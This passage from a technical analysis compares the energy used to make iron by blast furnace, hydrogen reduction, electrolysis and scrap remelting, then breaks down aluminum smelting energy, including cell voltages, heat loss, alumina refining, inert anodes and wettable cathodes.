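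Nearly all the energy goes into making the hydrogen. The best-documented plant is the pilot in Luleå, Sweden, owned by HYBRIT, a joint venture of the steelmaker SSAB, the mining company LKAB and the power company Vattenfall. Its electrolysers are rated to produce 910 cubic meters of hydrogen an hour from about 4.5 MW, according to HYBRIT's *Fossil-free steel production ready for industrialisation* (2024). That is 82 kg an hour, so each kilogram takes 55 kWh, and 54 kg takes 2.98 MWh, or 10.7 GJ.

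The minimum work for splitting that much water is 6.4 GJ, slightly less than the 6.66 GJ minimum for the iron, because hydrogen and iron bind oxygen about equally strongly. The shaft furnace therefore wastes little of the hydrogen's free energy. The electrolyser uses 4.3 GJ more than its minimum, so improving it would save more energy than improving the furnace. Each kilowatt-hour saved per kilogram of hydrogen would cut the energy needed for a tonne of iron by about 0.2 GJ.

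The furnace also needs heat. Reduction with carbon monoxide releases a little, but reduction with hydrogen absorbs about 0.9 GJ per tonne of iron if the water leaves as steam. *Solid Oxide Electrolysis Cells* (2025), a review of high-temperature electrolysers, describes a shaft at about 800 °C that takes in 1.5 times as much hydrogen as the reaction consumes, which keeps steam from building up and stalling the reaction. A plant can dry the exhaust and recycle the leftover hydrogen, so the electrolyser only has to replace the 54 kg consumed, plus leaks, but heating and cooling the surplus on every pass wastes some energy. The hot iron carries off another 0.5 GJ per tonne. With an allowance for exhaust heat and losses through the walls, 2 GJ per tonne is a reasonable estimate for heating.

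An arc furnace then melts the sponge iron. In the 1990s, these furnaces used 2.1 to 2.4 GJ per tonne to melt scrap. Sponge iron needs more because it still contains rock from the ore. Calculations by Fruehan and colleagues imply about 0.2 GJ extra. Any iron oxide left in the pellets would raise the energy needed further, but HYBRIT reports that 98 to 99 percent of the iron in its product is metallic.

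The total is then about 15.2 GJ per tonne of liquid iron, or 4.2 MWh:

| Step | GJ per tonne of iron |
|---|---|
| Electrolysis, 54 kg of hydrogen at 55 kWh/kg | 10.7 |
| Heating and the heat of reaction (estimate) | 2.0 |
| Melting in an arc furnace | 2.3–2.6 |
| Total | 15.0–15.3 |

That is 2.3 times the Gibbs floor, before pelletizing the ore. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Molten Oxide Electrolysis and Electrowinning* (2026), a briefing from a consultancy and an industry coalition, also gives 15 GJ per tonne of steel, made up of 9 GJ of hydrogen and 6 GJ of electricity. The agreement may be a coincidence. If the 6 GJ includes losses in the electrolyser, the two estimates describe the same plant. If the 9 GJ is hydrogen supplied ready-made, producing it would take 12 to 15 GJ of electricity, and the total would be 19 GJ or more. An industry that has to build its own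 power supply must count those losses.

Some researchers are trying to skip the separate melting step. *Beyond Tomorrow* (2026), an overview of ways to electrify heavy industry, describes furnaces in which an electric arc turns hydrogen into plasma hot enough to reduce and melt the ore at the same time. It also covers a cooler, microwave-generated plasma, which is difficult to scale up.

HYBRIT's results are the most extensive measurements of hydrogen reduction described here. By mid-2024 the pilot had run for 61 weeks, three-quarters of that time on hydrogen alone, and produced more than 5,000 tonnes of iron. A 10-tonne arc furnace turned some of it into more than 1,000 tonnes of steel. HYBRIT says the process is at least as energy-efficient as the industry's standards, but publishes no kilowatt-hours per tonne to support that. The 55 kWh/kg above is an equipment rating, not a measured average.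 The pilot's capacity is 1 tonne an hour, and the industrial demonstration at Gällivare was still to come in the company's timeline in *HYBRIT pilot scale* (Hyllander, 2025).

The project also stored hydrogen in a 100-cubic-meter steel-lined rock cavern at up to 250 times atmospheric pressure. The cavern holds roughly 1.8 tonnes at that pressure, enough to make a little over 30 tonnes of iron. According to Vattenfall's *HYBRIT* page, that storage could cut the variable cost of hydrogen by up to 40 percent. Storage lets the plant buy electricity when it is cheap, but it takes slightly more energy than using the hydrogen directly because the gas must be compressed.

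Stegra, another Swedish company, is trying to go straight to full scale with a plant under construction in Boden, which is meant to make 2.5 million tonnes of steel a year in its first phase. If all of that came from ore, the electrolysers would draw an average of about 850 MW at the HYBRIT pilot's rating. Stegra raised €1.4 billion in June 2026, according to Argus Media's *Stegra closes €1.4bn funding for low-carbon steel plant* (2026). By September it was short of money again, and the magazine Affärsvärlden put the need at 10 billion kronor or more, according to Realtid's *Tidningskällor* (2026). Silva (2026), in *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra*, reports that the government appointed a financial adviser, who began reviewing the company's finances on November 27. In Germany, Thyssenkrupp is renegotiating the funding for a €3 billion plant in Duisburg.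 The original terms required green hydrogen, which has proved too expensive and too scarce, according to Colliander (2026), in *Miljardsmäll för grönt stål*.

These are problems of cost and supply, not evidence that the chemistry fails. Because of them, nobody yet has energy figures from a full-size plant running on hydrogen.

### Splitting iron oxide with electricity

A plant can also skip the hydrogen and apply the current to the iron oxide itself. In molten oxide electrolysis, the ore dissolves in a bath of other liquid oxides at about 1,600 °C. Lambotte (2023), in *Carbon-free Iron for a Sustainable future*, gives the reactions for the cell that the U.S. company Boston Metal is developing. Iron forms at the cathode, the negative electrode, and oxygen at the anode:

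$$\mathrm{2\,Fe^{3+} + 6\,e^- \rightarrow 2\,Fe}, \qquad \mathrm{3\,O^{2-} \rightarrow \tfrac{3}{2}\,O_2 + 6\,e^-}$$

Liquid iron collects at the bottom of the cell, ready for casting. The anode is inert, meaning it is designed not to burn or dissolve, so the only gas leaving the cell is oxygen.

Three electrons per iron atom come to 1,440 ampere-hours per kilogram. The electricity use of any cell that makes iron from hematite this way is therefore

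$$E = \frac{1.44\,V}{\eta}\ \text{kWh/kg}$$

where V is the cell voltage and η is the current efficiency, the share of the current that ends up as recovered metal. A cell at 2 volts and 90 percent current efficiency would use 3.2 kWh/kg.

At room temperature, the Gibbs floor for iron corresponds to 1.29 volts. At 1,600 °C, the approximation used for aluminum's hot-cell voltage gives only about 0.5 volts for iron, but the current normally has to supply the heat too, as in an aluminum smelter. Even in a perfectly insulated cell with no wasted current, the reaction, heating and melting together require at least 1.67 volts.

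Real cells need more energy than the minimum because the bath resists the current and heat escapes through the walls. Some of the current also makes no metal, because iron ions can carry either two or three positive charges. An ion can pick up one electron at the cathode, drift to the anode and give it back.

Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission assume 4 MWh per tonne, or 14.4 GJ, which is 2.2 times the Gibbs floor. That corresponds to a cell voltage of 2.8 volts at perfect current efficiency, or 2.5 volts at 90 percent. The figure is plausible for a large, well-insulated cell, but it is a cost-model input, not a measurement.

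Boston Metal has published much less about energy than about tonnage. In a project for the U.S. Department of Energy that ended in January 2023, the company made 10 kg of iron in a pilot cell, then tried twice to make 100 kg in a week-long run. Lambotte reported that the second attempt went better than the first but produced less iron and ran for less time than planned. Lambotte did not give a voltage or current efficiency.

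In March 2025 Boston Metal started a larger cell with several anodes, and its chief executive said that "tonnage steel is flowing" from it, according to AIST's *Boston Metal Takes a Step Toward Commercializing Green Ironmaking Process* (2025). Canary Media's *Boston Metal forges path to commercialization for green steel process* describes a full-scale cell with 10 anodes, each about the size of half a basketball, that can make roughly a ton of iron a month. At 4 MWh per tonne, such a cell would use only about 5.5 kW on average, less than many home heating systems. A cell this small probably loses a lot of heat per tonne of iron, so even a published measurement of its energy use would be a poor guide to that of a large plant.

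Steel Times International reported that the company aimed to have a first steel demonstration plant in 2026. Its commercial work has focused first on more valuable metals, such as niobium, that it can recover from mining waste. CleanTechnica's *Boston Metal's Current Evidence Points To Critical Metals, Not Green Steel* (2026) concluded in June that the company still had to prove the process separately for bulk iron.

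#### Low-temperature cells

Other companies run the electrolysis close to the boiling point of water, or below it, and get solid iron. In an alkaline version, fine particles of hematite react at the cathode while suspended in a caustic solution:

$$\mathrm{Fe_2O_3 + 3\,H_2O + 6\,e^- \rightarrow 2\,Fe + 6\,OH^-}$$

At the anode, the hydroxide turns back into water and oxygen. Together, the two reactions again split hematite into iron and oxygen, so the minimum voltage is still close to 1.29 volts. The main competing reaction is one in which water can take up electrons and release hydrogen. Current that makes hydrogen does not make iron, although the plant could collect the gas as fuel.

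Electra, a Colorado company, uses an acid version. It dissolves the ore and deposits iron from the solution onto metal plates by electrowinning, which copper and zinc producers have long used. Its pilot plant works at 60 °C and makes iron that is more than 99 percent pure, according to EnergyTech's *Electra Commissions Pilot Plant in Colorado to Create Emissions-Free Iron* (2024). Dissolving the ore lets Electra use grades with too much alumina and silica for a blast furnace, because most of the rock stays out of the metal.

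Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission assume that electrowinning takes 4.2 MWh (15.1 GJ) per tonne of steel. This probably includes melting, since they pair electrowinning with an arc furnace, and electrolysis alone would then take about 3.5 MWh. If melting is extra, the total is closer to 17.5 GJ. The assumed figure can't be checked against Electra's pilot, because the sources for the pilot give purity and temperature but no electricity use.

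Low-temperature cells could suit solar power better, whatever their efficiency. A cell at 60 °C can stop at night and restart in the morning, but the molten bath in a 1,600 °C cell freezes if it loses power. An industry running on solar panels would have to build batteries to keep the hot cell running overnight, and the energy used to make them would offset some of the advantage of making liquid iron in one step.

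Electra's next plant, a demonstration unit planned to start in mid-2026, would make up to 500 tonnes a year, according to Canary Media's *Electra announces deals with Meta, Nucor to scale its clean iron tech*. The company has also borrowed $30 million from J.P. Morgan toward a first commercial plant, SteelOrbis reports. Volteron, an alkaline project in Europe, aims to make 40,000 to 80,000 tonnes a year from 2027. The Australian government is helping to pay for a pilot that uses molten salts at 400 to 450 °C and would make about 1 tonne a day, then 10, according to Argus Media. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission put a typical commercial plant at about 1 million tonnes a year and don't expect widespread commercial use of iron electrolysis before the early to mid 2030s.

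### Scrap in a growing stock

Melting scrap takes less energy than any other way of making steel. An arc furnace needs 2.1 to 2.4 GJ per tonne, about a third of the Gibbs minimum for making iron from ore. Fruehan and colleagues describe the energy for reducing the original ore as "invested" in the scrap.

The trouble is that scrap comes from things people built earlier. Suppose that equipment lasts L years, that recyclers recover all of it, and that steel output doubles every T years. The scrap available now equals the output of L years ago, so the share of today's output it can supply is

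$$s = 2^{-L/T}$$

At historical growth rates, scrap could supply a considerable share of new steel. World steel output was 850 million tonnes in 2000 and 1,849 million in 2025, according to worldsteel's annual statistics in Chinese, *世界钢铁统计数据2026* (2026). If all the steel made in 2000 had come back as scrap after 25 years, it could have supplied 46 percent of the steel made in 2025.

If output doubles every year and equipment lasts ten years, the share is about 0.1 percent. If equipment wore out in two years, the share would rise to 25 percent, but only because the industry would be replacing its machines so often. Remelting offcuts from the industry's own factories saves energy but adds no iron beyond what the plants have already reduced.

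The existing economy's scrap is a partial exception. Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission put demand for steel made from scrap at 470 million tonnes in 2020, and an automated industry that was still small could buy or collect some of the scrap. It could also dismantle old ships, cars and buildings faster than people do now. Both sources would help only while the new industry's demand was small compared with the old economy's stock. After that, nearly every additional tonne has to come from ore, so the energy needed per tonne depends mainly on the energy for reduction.

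### The routes on one boundary

The final comparison covers the energy used to turn ore at the plant gate into liquid iron, including coking and ore preparation but not mining or rolling. The 1990s figures for coking and ore preparation in the blast furnace route are per tonne of steel, so they have to be converted. A tonne of steel contained about 0.8 tonnes of hot metal, which raises them to 5.3 to 6.1 GJ per tonne of hot metal. Subtracting the 1.6 GJ of fuel in the dissolved carbon from the total for coking, ore preparation and the furnace, then dividing by the 95 percent of hot metal that is iron, gives 17.6 to 19.5 GJ per tonne of iron. Making pellets for the hydrogen route adds 2.2 to 2.5 GJ. The electrolysis figures include no ore preparation, although low-temperature cells would need some energy to grind or dissolve the ore.

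On this boundary, hydrogen saves almost no energy compared with an old blast furnace. If we don't count the preparation steps, hydrogen uses 2.3 times the minimum energy, compared with 1.8 to 2.0 times for the blast furnace. Molten oxide electrolysis, at 2.2 times, also uses more than the blast furnace itself, and most of its advantage comes from not needing coke ovens and sinter plants. An industry that runs on its own electricity has to choose between the electric routes. At 17.5 GJ per tonne, one kilowatt running for a day makes about 5 kg of iron, compared with 13 kg at the minimum.

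| Route | Ore and coke preparation, GJ/t | Reduction and melting, GJ/t | Total, GJ/t | Multiple of the Gibbs floor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | 5.6–6.4 | 12.0–13.1 | 17.6–19.5 | 2.6–2.9 | Plant averages, 1990s |
| Hydrogen, then arc furnace | 2.2–2.5 | 15.0–15.3 | 17.2–17.8 | 2.6–2.7 | Electrolyser rating, 1990s furnace data and estimated heating |
| Molten oxide electrolysis | – | 14.4 | 14.4 | 2.2 | Assumed for a future plant |
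| Low-temperature electrolysis, then arc furnace | – | 15.1–17.7 | 15.1–17.7 | 2.3–2.7 | Assumed for a future plant |
| Scrap in an arc furnace | – | 2.1–2.4 | 2.1–2.4 | 0.3–0.4 (no reduction) | Plant averages, 1990s |

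## Aluminum: where the electricity goes in a smelter

Every commercial aluminum smelter uses the Hall-Héroult process, whereas ironmakers can choose between furnaces, hydrogen and electric cells. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France invented the process independently in 1886. Its basic form has barely changed in 140 years, according to *'Zero-emission' aluminum production switches up the chemical equation* (Uko, 2026).

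### The Hall-Héroult cell

Alumina melts only above 2,000 °C, so smelters dissolve it in molten cryolite, a salt of sodium, aluminum and fluorine, at 950 to 980 °C. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a typical modern cell as a steel box 9 to 12 meters long and 3 to 4 meters wide, lined with insulation and carbon. Carbon blocks called anodes hang into the bath from above. Current flows from them through 4 or 5 centimeters of bath to the cathode, a pool of liquid aluminum on the cell floor. Aluminum ions gain electrons there and join the pool. At the anodes, oxygen combines with carbon and bubbles away as carbon dioxide, so the blocks wear down and workers replace them about every four weeks.

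A smelter connects 150 or more of these cells in series, so the same current passes through all of them. The current sets how much metal a cell can make, and the voltage sets how much energy that takes. The formula for iron cells applies here too, with aluminum's 2,980 ampere-hours per kilogram in place of iron's 1,440. V is again the cell voltage and η the current efficiency:

$$E = \frac{2.98\,V}{\eta}\ \text{kWh/kg}$$

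Current is wasted mostly because a little of the newly made aluminum dissolves in the bath, drifts up to the carbon dioxide bubbles and turns back into alumina. The first commercial cells had current efficiencies of 75 to 78 percent, and good modern ones reach 94 to 96 percent.

A cell at 4.1 volts and 94 percent current efficiency uses 13.0 kWh/kg. The 4.6 volts given earlier as a working voltage is somewhat high for a recent cell, and would mean 14.6 kWh/kg at the same efficiency. The Department's figures for typical cells in 1999, 12.9 to 13.5 kWh/kg, correspond to 4.1 to 4.3 volts at 95 percent current efficiency.

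Raising the current efficiency from 94 to 100 percent would save only 0.8 kWh/kg. Nearly all the remaining potential savings would come from lowering the voltage.

### Where the 4.1 volts go

The reaction needs 1.2 volts at 960 °C with a carbon anode. The rest of the cell's voltage overcomes electrical resistance or makes the reaction run fast enough to be useful. The table gives a representative split of the voltage in a modern cell. Entries other than the reaction voltage can differ by a tenth of a volt or more between designs.

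| Part of the voltage | Volts | kWh/kg at 94 percent current efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Extra voltage at the electrode surfaces | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Resistance of the bath | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Resistance of the carbon anodes and cathode | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Conductors between cells | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.1 | 13.0 |

The extra voltage at the electrode surfaces, called overvoltage, arises mostly at the anode, where oxygen has to bond with solid carbon before it can leave. The overvoltage would fall to almost nothing if the cell ran very slowly.

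The bath takes the largest share. Molten cryolite conducts well for a salt, with a resistivity of roughly 0.45 ohm-centimeters, but each square centimeter of anode carries about 0.8 amperes. The voltage drop across a 4-centimeter gap is therefore 1.4 volts, and gas bubbles under the anode add a little more by blocking part of the current's path. Each millimeter of gap adds about 0.036 volts, or 0.11 kWh per kilogram of aluminum.

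Smelters can't lower the anodes too far because the current creates magnetic forces that stir the aluminum pool and raise waves on it. The metal moves at around 5 centimeters a second. If a wave touches an anode, current flows straight through the metal without producing more aluminum. Even without a short circuit, dissolved aluminum reaches the bubbles faster when the gap is narrow, which lowers the current efficiency.

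### Why half the input leaves as heat

Some of the voltage above 1.2 V is needed because the current also has to supply the heat that the reaction absorbs and warm the alumina and the metal. Including the heat in the exhaust gas, the process needs about 6.3 kWh/kg of electricity, as given earlier. A cell using 13.0 kWh/kg therefore loses about 6.7 kWh/kg.

*Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* explains why smelters can't simply insulate ordinary cells to reduce heat loss. Molten cryolite corrodes nearly every affordable wall material, so smelters protect the sidewalls with a layer of frozen bath, called the ledge. The bath freezes only against a cooler wall, and the liquid keeps heating the ledge. To keep the ledge from melting, 9 to 14 kilowatts must leave through every square meter of sidewall. The steel outside runs at 350 to 500 °C. If engineers add insulation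 without reducing the heat that reaches the ledge, the ledge melts, and the wall can fail within a working day.

The top of the cell has a similar problem. Workers cover the carbon anodes with alumina and crushed frozen bath to hold in heat and fumes and keep the anodes from burning in air. Thickening the cover makes its lower layers hotter. Between about 680 and 720 °C part of the cover starts to melt, and above that it can sag or collapse, leaving holes that let out more heat than the extra thickness saved. The top accounts for 47 to 55 percent of a modern cell's heat loss and the walls for 30 to 40 percent.

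The bath also has to stay slightly above its freezing point, by a margin called the superheat. If the superheat is too small, cold alumina freezes bath around itself and sinks as sludge, which settles on the cathode and disturbs the current. If it is too large, the ledge melts. Researchers at the University of Auckland simulated a 360-kiloampere cell under five sets of conditions. One case had a superheat below 5 °C and would probably have clogged with sludge. Another had no ledge left. Only the cases at 7.6 and 10 °C looked possibly workable, and both needed to lose about 35 kilowatts more heat through the top to keep the cover stable, which is roughly 0.3 kWh/kg for a cell of that size.

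The surplus heat therefore maintains a container that the bath can't dissolve, but this takes a great deal of energy. Cells could be insulated much better if their walls survived without a ledge or if their cooling could be controlled. The Auckland group has developed heat exchangers to control cooling at the sidewalls. In its simulation, combining these exchangers with a matching cut in heat loss from the top and a lower current reduces consumption to about 11 kWh/kg, but also reduces the cell's output by a quarter. As of 2014, the group had tested the exchangers only in the laboratory and had not tested the changes to the top.

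Capturing the escaping heat for use elsewhere would recover less energy than the amount of heat suggests. If 35 percent of the 6.7 kWh/kg of escaping heat leaves through walls at 400 °C, at most about 1.3 kWh/kg could be converted to work. An engine that captured half of that would return 5 percent of the smelter's electricity.

### Records, averages and the measuring points

The first cells used more than 40 kWh/kg, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Given their current efficiency, they ran at about 10 volts. By 1948 typical cells used 18.5 to 19 kWh/kg. Over the next half-century, builders made cells several times larger and spread the current over more anode area, cutting the amperes per square centimeter by a third. Automatic feeders replaced large doses of alumina every one to four hours with small doses about once a minute. By 1999 typical cells used 12.9 to 13.5 kWh/kg.

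Progress since then has been slow. *Recent Research* describes 13.0 kWh/kg as the industry benchmark for many years. The Alouette smelter in Quebec then reached 12.6 to 12.7 kWh/kg by calming the metal pool and narrowing the gap between it and the anodes, while raising the current. Several Chinese smelters reached 12.8 kWh/kg by using low current density and heavy conductors. Their current efficiency was only 90 or 91 percent, which implies a cell voltage of about 3.9 volts. At the same voltage and 94 percent efficiency, they would have used 12.3 kWh/kg.

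Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the energy figure also depends on where engineers measure the voltage. For the 4.1-volt cell in the table above, the figure is 13.0 kWh/kg if they measure from one cell to the next, but 12.4 kWh/kg if they leave out the 0.2 volts in the conductors between cells. The smelter pays for the energy used in those conductors either way.

The choice of measuring points can therefore change a smelter's reported energy use by more than Alouette improved on the old benchmark. A smelter that measures the same way before and after a change can still trust the difference. Comparisons between companies are much weaker evidence, and a claimed lead of 0.2 or 0.3 kWh/kg may not be real.

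A change in the amount of metal in the cell causes another error. The pool in a typical 1999 cell covers 40 to 45 square meters, so each centimeter of depth holds about a tonne. If the pool sinks by 1 centimeter during a month-long test, that tonne is counted as new production and the energy figure is 0.17 kWh/kg too low.

The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* defines two figures for the electricity use of an entire plant. The DC figure covers the direct current supplied to the cells. The AC figure is based on the alternating current that enters the smelter, so it also includes losses in converting it to direct current, pollution control and other auxiliary equipment. Both exclude casting and anode production. The AC figure seems to be about 0.5 kWh/kg higher, since different sources give 13.5 kWh/kg AC and 13.0 kWh/kg DC for good smelters of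 the same period.

*Energy efficiency improvement and GHG abatement* (Kermeli, ter Weer and colleagues, 2014) gives a world average of 14.8 kWh/kg AC for 2009, down from 17 in the 1980s and 21 in the 1950s. It fell by 0.4 percent a year over the two decades before 2009. If that rate continued, the average reached about 13.9 kWh/kg AC in 2025. This extrapolation is uncertain because China's smelters are newer than most and now dominate the total. They made 44.2 million of the world's 73.78 million tonnes in 2025, or 60 percent, according to Mysteel's *IAI* (2026).

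Chinese smelters still differ widely in efficiency. The Chinese government's plan for the aluminum industry, *铝产业高质量发展实施方案（2025—2027年）*, calls for more than 30 percent of smelting capacity to meet the country's top efficiency benchmark by 2027, which could still leave up to 70 percent short of it. Capacity below a lower baseline must upgrade or close.

### Counting the anodes and the alumina

Electricity is only part of the energy a smelter uses. The reaction needs 0.33 kg of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, but smelters with prebaked anodes, the modern type, consume about 0.43 kg. Some of the extra carbon burns in air, and some goes into making aluminum that then turns back into alumina. The 0.43 kg contains 14.1 MJ, or 3.9 kWh, of chemical energy. Baking the anodes takes another 1.6 MJ, based on energy figures from Kermeli and colleagues.

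Refining bauxite into alumina takes far more energy. In the Bayer process, plants dissolve ground bauxite in hot caustic soda under pressure, filter out the undissolved residue (red mud) and cool the liquid until aluminum hydroxide crystallizes. A kiln then drives the water out of the crystals, which leaves alumina. Dissolving the ore and evaporating water take 4 to 10 GJ per tonne of alumina, the kiln takes 3 to 4.5 GJ, and electricity adds about 1 GJ.

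The 2009 world average for all of this was 14.6 GJ per tonne of alumina. Making a kilogram of aluminum requires at least 1.89 kg of alumina, so refining used 27.6 MJ per kilogram of metal. This is almost as much as the minimum Gibbs free energy needed to reduce the alumina, 29.3 MJ/kg. Refining does not reduce the number of aluminum-oxygen bonds the smelter must break, and the minimum for refining is only 0.3 MJ/kg in free energy, or 3.4 MJ/kg if the water leaves as steam.

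Much of the energy goes into heating and cooling liquor that circulates back to the start of the process. A plant that gets more alumina from each cubic meter of liquor has to pump and heat less of it. Energy use also depends on the ore. Gibbsite dissolves fairly easily, but boehmite and diaspore, which contain less water, need higher temperatures and pressures. Ores with a lot of silica may need sintering, in which the plant roasts the ore with other minerals, and pure sintering takes 36 to 40.5 GJ per tonne. China averaged 19.4 GJ per tonne in 2009, against 10.5 in Australia. China's figure has probably improved a lot since, because its refineries were quickly abandoning sintering. The combined Bayer-sinter process made 88 percent of Chinese alumina in 2005 and 15 percent in 2009.

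The next table adds up the energy needed to turn bauxite at the refinery gate into liquid aluminum. The right-hand column combines good practice from different plants: a smelter using 13.5 kWh/kg AC, efficient anode baking, and a refinery using 7 GJ per tonne of alumina.

| MJ per kg of aluminum | World average, 2009 | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Smelter electricity (AC) | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| Carbon in the anodes | 14.1 | 14.1 |
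| Baking the anodes | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Refining alumina | 27.6 | 13.2 |
| Total | 96.6 | 77.1 |
| Multiple of the Gibbs floor | 3.3 | 2.6 |

If the energy used in smelting and refining kept falling by 0.4 percent a year through 2025, the average would drop to about 92 MJ/kg, or 3.1 times the minimum. Mining the bauxite and casting the metal would add only 1 or 2 MJ/kg.

About three-quarters of the gap between the columns is in the refinery. An earlier study that Kermeli and colleagues cite similarly estimated that using the best available technology everywhere would cut energy use in making aluminum by 24 percent, with refineries providing 80 percent of the savings. Electricity is such a large part of smelters' costs that they have worked for a century to use less of it, so they have less left to gain from existing technology.

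The refinery's heat is also easier to supply. Even difficult ores dissolve at around 250 °C, and only 43 percent of the heat at that temperature is exergy. Burning fuel to raise steam for this wastes more than half of the work the fuel could have done. A solar-powered industry could collect some of the heat directly with mirrors, or compress spent steam with electricity and reuse it. The kiln runs too hot for either method to replace its burners easily.

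Aluminum's energy use is much higher when measured as primary energy. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 3.01 kWh of fuel for each kilowatt-hour from the average U.S. grid. At that ratio, the 2009 smelter average alone becomes 160 MJ/kg, and the full total becomes 204 MJ/kg, or seven times the Gibbs floor. A solar-powered industry would avoid these fuel losses.

On the delivered basis, one kilowatt running for a day makes about 0.9 kg of aluminum at the 2009 average, compared with about 5 kg of iron by the hydrogen route. Remelting scrap takes roughly 5 percent as much energy as making new aluminum. China aims to produce more than 15 million tonnes of recycled aluminum in 2027, a third of what its smelters now make. But an industry that doubles every year would soon run short of old aluminum, for the same reason it would run short of old steel.

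### Inert anodes

Inert anodes, which Boston Metal uses in its iron cells, would also end an aluminum smelter's direct carbon emissions, but carbon would no longer help split the alumina, so the reaction voltage at 960 °C would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 volts. If nothing else changed, a 4.1-volt cell would need 5.1 volts and use 16.2 kWh/kg.

A cell with inert anodes would use 3.2 kWh/kg more electricity than a conventional cell but slightly less energy in total, because the conventional cell consumes carbon equivalent to 3.9 kWh/kg on top of its 13.0 kWh/kg of electricity. Conventional anodes are mostly petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining. As long as an automated industry can buy coke from the existing economy, inert anodes would increase the load on its solar panels. Once it outgrew that supply, it would have to spend energy making carbon, and inert anodes would look much better.

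Inert anodes could save electricity elsewhere in the cell. Oxygen usually forms on them with less overvoltage than carbon dioxide does on carbon, perhaps 0.4 volts less. They also keep their shape, so a designer can place them closer to the cathode. *Recent Research* says they could bring consumption below 11 kWh/kg, but that this would still require solving the heat problems of the ledge and the crust. With the oxygen leaving hot, an inert-anode cell needs 9.3 kWh/kg for the process alone, so at 11 kWh/kg it could lose only 1.7 kWh/kg as heat, a quarter of what an ordinary cell loses.

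ELYSIS, a joint venture of the aluminum producers Alcoa and Rio Tinto, has built the largest inert-anode cell described here. It first made aluminum in a 100-kiloampere cell in 2021, and in November 2025 it announced that it had started a 450-kiloampere cell at the end of an existing line in Alma, Quebec. At full current and 94 percent current efficiency, that cell would make about 3.4 tonnes a day, as much as a large conventional one. Rio Tinto is also building a demonstration plant at its Arvida smelter.

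In CIM Magazine's *ELYSIS achieves commercial size cell milestone*, ELYSIS chief executive François Perras says the next step is to test several cells for several years, and he expects the technology to mature by the end of the decade. He expects operating costs to fall by 15 percent and says the anodes last more than 30 times as long as conventional ones, which would be over two years. The large cell had only just started, so that lifetime must come from smaller cells or from projections. Neither the interview nor the company's announcement gives a cell voltage or energy figure. Lower operating costs don't imply lower energy use, since the savings could come from no longer making and changing carbon anodes.

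The start-up is good evidence that the anodes work at industrial current. It is still unknown whether the cell uses more electricity than the ones beside it. A year later, ELYSIS and its competitors have yet to run a whole plant without carbon anodes. CRU Group's *Innovation drives progress in low carbon aluminium production* (2026) describes the technologies for replacing carbon anodes as nearing commercial-scale demonstration.

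### Wettable cathodes

Liquid aluminum beads up on carbon, as water does on wax, so an ordinary cell needs a deep pool to cover the floor. A wettable cathode has a surface, usually containing titanium diboride, on which aluminum spreads into a thin film. The metal drains into a sump, so there is no deep pool in which large waves can form. Narrowing the gap between the electrodes from 4 to 2 centimeters would save about 0.7 volts, or 2.3 kWh/kg.

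Developers have worked on this for decades with little commercial success. The special surfaces corrode, and *Recent Research* reports that lumps of alumina and crust quickly spoil the draining channels. Chinese smelters installed many cells with ridged cathodes that serve a similar purpose, but a flat cathode with better heat retention outperformed them in sustained tests.

A narrow gap also generates much less of the heat that keeps the ledge and the bath in balance, so the cell has to lose less heat. Dupuis (2019), in *Second Attempt to Break 10 kWh/kg Energy Consumption Barrier*, describes a computer design for a very wide cell that reaches 10.2 kWh/kg. Its shallower metal pool leaves room for a thicker lining. By the same arithmetic as before, the cell would lose about 3.9 kWh/kg as heat, over 40 percent less than an ordinary cell. Nobody has built one, and whether it could run for years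 would depend on the ledge, feeding and anode replacement.

The table applies the voltage formula to four designs, all at 94 percent current efficiency. Only the top row describes a cell in normal commercial use. The others are estimates, and the last assumes 0.4 volts less overvoltage.

| Design | Volts | Electricity, kWh/kg | Carbon, kWh/kg | Total, kWh/kg | Multiple of the Gibbs floor | Heat loss allowed, kWh/kg |
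|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon anodes, 4 cm gap | 4.1 | 13.0 | 3.9 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Carbon anodes, wettable cathode, 2 cm gap | 3.4 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Inert anodes, 4 cm gap | 5.1 | 16.2 | – | 16.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Inert anodes, wettable cathode, 2 cm gap | 4.0 | 12.6 | – | 12.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The combined design uses nearly the same amount of electricity as today's cells and no carbon. It would bring smelting to about one and a half times the Gibbs floor if the cell could run with half the usual heat loss. All four rows leave out alumina refining, which would add 13 MJ/kg (3.7 kWh/kg) even at a good refinery.

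### Chloride electrolysis and carbothermic reduction

Hydro, a Norwegian producer, is developing a different process called HalZero. It converts alumina to aluminum chloride, then splits the chloride with electricity and returns the chlorine to the first step. In November 2026 Uko reported that researchers had made aluminum this way. The work is at Hydro's technology center in Porsgrunn, so HalZero is at an earlier stage than the ELYSIS cell.

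Splitting aluminum chloride takes at least 6.5 kWh/kg at room temperature, a fifth less than the 8.15 for alumina, but the plant still has to remove the oxygen to make the chloride. Carbon or carbon monoxide can do this, which produces carbon dioxide. To avoid emitting it, the plant has to turn it back into a reductant and release the oxygen. If the reductant is carbon monoxide, that step takes at least another 4.0 kWh/kg and raises the minimum to about 10.4. The 2.3 kWh/kg above alumina's Gibbs minimum leaves as heat when the chloride forms, and probably only part of that heat is useful.

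Chloride cells have practical advantages that could outweigh this. They run at around 700 °C instead of 960 °C and don't have to contain molten cryolite. But a figure for the electrolytic cell alone would understate the energy the process uses, just as leaving out the carbon does for a Hall-Héroult cell. The useful figure will be the electricity for the whole loop, including the recovery of carbon and chlorine.

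Carbothermic reduction heats alumina with carbon, much as a blast furnace heats iron ore, and uses no electrolysis. The minimum of 7.32 kWh/kg given earlier is well below the 13 kWh/kg of a working smelter, but it covers only the heat. The reaction also consumes 0.67 kg of carbon per kilogram of aluminum, twice the minimum for electrolysis, and this carbon has a fuel value of 6.1 kWh. The heat and carbon total 13.4 kWh/kg, of which 4.4 kWh leaves in carbon monoxide. A plant that can't use this gas needs at least the full 13.4 kWh/kg, before any losses.

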